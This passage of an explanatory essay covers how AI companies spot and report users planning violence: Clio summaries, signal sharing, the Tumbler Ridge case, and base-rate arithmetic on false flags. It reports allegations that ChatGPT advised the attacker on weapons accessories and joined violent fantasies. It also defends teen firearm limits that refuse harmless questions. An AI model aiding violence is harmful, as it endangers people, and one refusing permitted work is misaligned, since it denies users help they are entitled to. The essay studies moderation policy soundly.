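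Developers describe how they link accounts only in general terms. Similar content can prompt an investigation, and evidence from other sites can show what the accounts are for. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. The accounts promoted a supposed research institute whose website contained copied academic work. A group of friends sharing a joke will rarely leave so much evidence.

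Bulk summaries are probably most useful against a craze. Anthropic ran Clio after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, because it couldn't predict every way people would use the feature. A similar system for an image generator might have shown a sudden rise in requests to put a strange man in somebody's living room, even if nobody had thought to look for that prank. Early notice is especially valuable when a bypass is spreading. But Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, so it would be a poor way to find someone planning an attack alone.

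### Sharing information between companies

A developer may know who made a fake, and the social platform where it appeared knows who posted it and who reacted to it with laughter. Companies share some of this information, including tips that led to some of the cases in their threat reports. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* described the need for many organisations to coordinate against online predators. It linked to Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about accounts that may be involved in child sexual abuse.

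Companies would probably find it harder to share signals about jokes and threats than about images of child sexual abuse. Such an image is illegal whatever the sender's motive, so another company can act on it without knowing much about the sender. But the meaning of "I'm going to blow up the school" depends on who typed it, to whom and what came before. A company that receives only the sentence may not be able to tell whether it was a joke, and a pupil who made one stupid joke could lose his accounts on several services.

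Competition may also discourage sharing. Tamkin and colleagues note that developers have commercial reasons to keep usage data private, because competitors could use it to learn about their customers. Privacy law can restrict what a company shares, and encryption can prevent even the platform from reading a group's messages. Sharing between companies would not cover someone running an open-weight model at home until he posted the result.

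### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims died at a secondary school she had once attended. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to contact the police. They banned her but did not find "credible and imminent planning". According to 1News (2026), the company's threshold for contacting the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

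British Columbia has sued OpenAI, alleging that the safety team recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders overruled it. If that is true, the staff who read the messages thought the evidence was strong enough to contact the police, and a better detector would not have helped.

The word "imminent" set a demanding standard. U.S. prosecutors allege that the attacker discussed her preparations with an American man on Discord from November 2025. If her planning began around then, OpenAI's staff could have understood every message correctly in June and still found no plan. Research on leakage suggests that attackers often talk about violence long before they prepare for it, so a company that waits for signs of an imminent attack may miss the period when they talk most freely.

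The ban also did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT advised her on weapons accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If some of that happened after June, OpenAI missed another chance to notice her.

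Much of the evidence about her audience was on other platforms. *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (Shen, 2026) reports that the criminal complaint against the American describes months of discussion on Discord and an attempt to livestream the killings on Twitch. Prosecutors also allege that, the day before the attack, the attacker told him she didn't want to go ahead unless she was certain somebody would livestream it. This suggests that an audience mattered a great deal to her, although the complaint also describes anger at people she felt had mistreated her.

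Canadian police at first believed that she acted alone. The American now faces a charge of conspiracy to murder, which no court has yet decided. He allegedly tried to talk her out of the attack but never told the police. David Eby, premier of British Columbia at the time of the shooting, responded to the complaint by saying that companies must report conversations about causing harm.

OpenAI changed its rules in several stages:

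| When | Change |
|---|---|
| Some months before the February letter | Experts in mental health and behaviour began helping with difficult cases, and OpenAI loosened its criteria for referrals |
| February 2026 | OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds |
| April 2026 | OpenAI published a description of its referral policy |
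| October 2026 | OpenAI announced less detail about past mass attacks, stricter weapons limits for teenagers, the power to end chats fixated on hurting someone, and a safety report every six months |

Under the looser criteria, OpenAI can refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. But she dated the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, which probably means before the shooting. Her letter doesn't mention any review of earlier bans. Such a review might have led OpenAI to report the account in time.

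A referral might still not have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family's home over the attacker's mental health, and had once seized guns there and returned them. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to do more, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

### How much evidence should a report require?

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more people who are planning violence, but it also flags far more who are not. Suppose 10 in every million users plan violence, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of everyone else. For each million users, it flags 9 people who are planning violence and about 1,000 who aren't, so about one in 112 flagged users is a real case.

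In general,

chance that a flagged person is planning violence = *b* × *c* / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of users planning violence, *c* the share of those people the detector catches and *f* the share of others it wrongly flags. A detector that caught all ten would improve the odds only to one in 101. Cutting the wrong flags to a tenth would improve them to about one in 12, so a developer gains much more by making fewer false accusations than by catching the last planner.

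Jokes and boasting make such improvements difficult. The next table divides the same million users into three groups. It assumes that the detector flags 30 per cent of people who joke or boast about violence, and that human reviewers then clear half of those flagged and 95 per cent of the other harmless users flagged.

| Users | Number | Flagged by the detector | Left after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
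| Planning violence | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Joking or boasting about it | 2,000 | 600 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 997,990 | 998 | 50 |
| Share planning violence | 0.001% | 0.6% | 2% |

Reviewers can usually recognise a novelist or somebody playing Dungeons & Dragons, but they will have more trouble with a boy who chose his words to sound frightening. Without the jokers and boasters, 14 per cent of the people still flagged after review would be planning violence. If a craze for shocking a chatbot increased the number of jokers tenfold, only about one in 380 would be.

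For a single user, it is reasonable to argue that a school shooting is so terrible that even a one-in-112 chance deserves a report. But with 100 million users, police would receive about 100,900 reports, including 900 real ones. If they could properly investigate only 1,000 and chose them at random, they would reach about nine people planning violence. If a stricter threshold gave them 1,000 reports, a tenth of them real, they would reach 100.

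OpenAI's actual referrals are much rarer than the flags in this example. The company announced that it made more than 200 between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. OpenAI didn't publish figures for earlier quarters or say how many referrals led to arrests, so nobody outside the company can judge whether its threshold is too high or too low.

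OpenAI linked to news of a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and orders to stay away from his son. Those dates put his arrest around 20 June, so his case can't be one of the referrals from July to September. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have protected the child, but the case also shows how much a user can lose before a trial.

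Human review also depends on having enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Other developers face the same choices but explain them less publicly. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic reported two conversations to police within six weeks and has not published a threshold for doing so.

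### Privacy, play and reports from friends

Most people who mention violence to a chatbot are harmless. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that such talk may be fictional, historical, political or personal. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. If users think such mistakes could bring the police, some will stop writing horror stories with a chatbot. Others may stop telling it about violent thoughts that frighten them, and it then can't direct them to help.

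Teenagers have more reason to worry than adults, because they often boast and may not know how a remark will look to a stranger. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reports that the limits apply even when a question "appears harmless". That will frustrate a sixteen-year-old who hunts with his family or is writing about the First World War. Still, being refused an answer would harm him much less than a police search of his bedroom, so a developer can reasonably restrict information on weaker evidence than it would need to report him to the police.

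People who know a user can often judge him better than a reviewer. They may know that he makes the same joke every week, or that he has stopped joking. Relatives and friends often know of a lone attacker's intention beforehand and can find evidence that no AI company has. The Associated Press article *Washington police arrest teen planning Columbine-like attack* (2019) describes a mother who reported her 17-year-old son's journal, which contained a date, a choice of weapons and plans to kill her.

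Suppose that, in a population of a million, ten people are planning violence. Friends and relatives report five of them and wrongly report 20 other people. They miss more real cases than the detector, but one in five of their reports is right. A flag from the detector would then add less evidence than it seems to, because someone who boasts to friends may also boast to a chatbot. If the detector flagged 90 per cent of the five real cases and half of the 20 people wrongly reported, the share of real cases would rise only from 20 per cent of those reported to about 31 per cent of those also flagged.

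These numbers are invented, and relying on friends to report misuse also has weaknesses. Pupils may keep quiet for fear of being called informers, and a friend may be part of the plan. People can also make false reports for fun or revenge, as one Kiwi Farms member did.

Reports don't always bring quick action either. The RCMP's *Alleged threats of school shooting* (2026), a news release from Canada's national police, describes a case that began in July 2025, when police in Louisville, Kentucky, learned of alleged threats by a local 15-year-old on Discord. They traced a contact to British Columbia, where police announced a charge against a pupil eight months later. paNOW reports that the charge followed a spate of threats against schools in the province that year, and even threats that turn out to be jokes take up police time.

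Developers should probably use bulk monitoring mainly to find crazes and fix the tools behind them, and give more weight to people's reports when judging an individual. Police should hear about any specific, believable threat, whoever notices it. If a teenager's words are alarming but vague, talking to a parent or school first seems better, provided those adults are safe to contact and know what to do.

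Reports from victims are especially useful for sexual deepfakes and other humiliating pictures, because the harm has already happened and there is less need to guess the creator's intent. If the pupil's classmate sends the picture of her to the app's developer and says where she saw it, the developer learns that the pupil showed it to others. It can then look for his account alone, without reviewing what everyone else has made.
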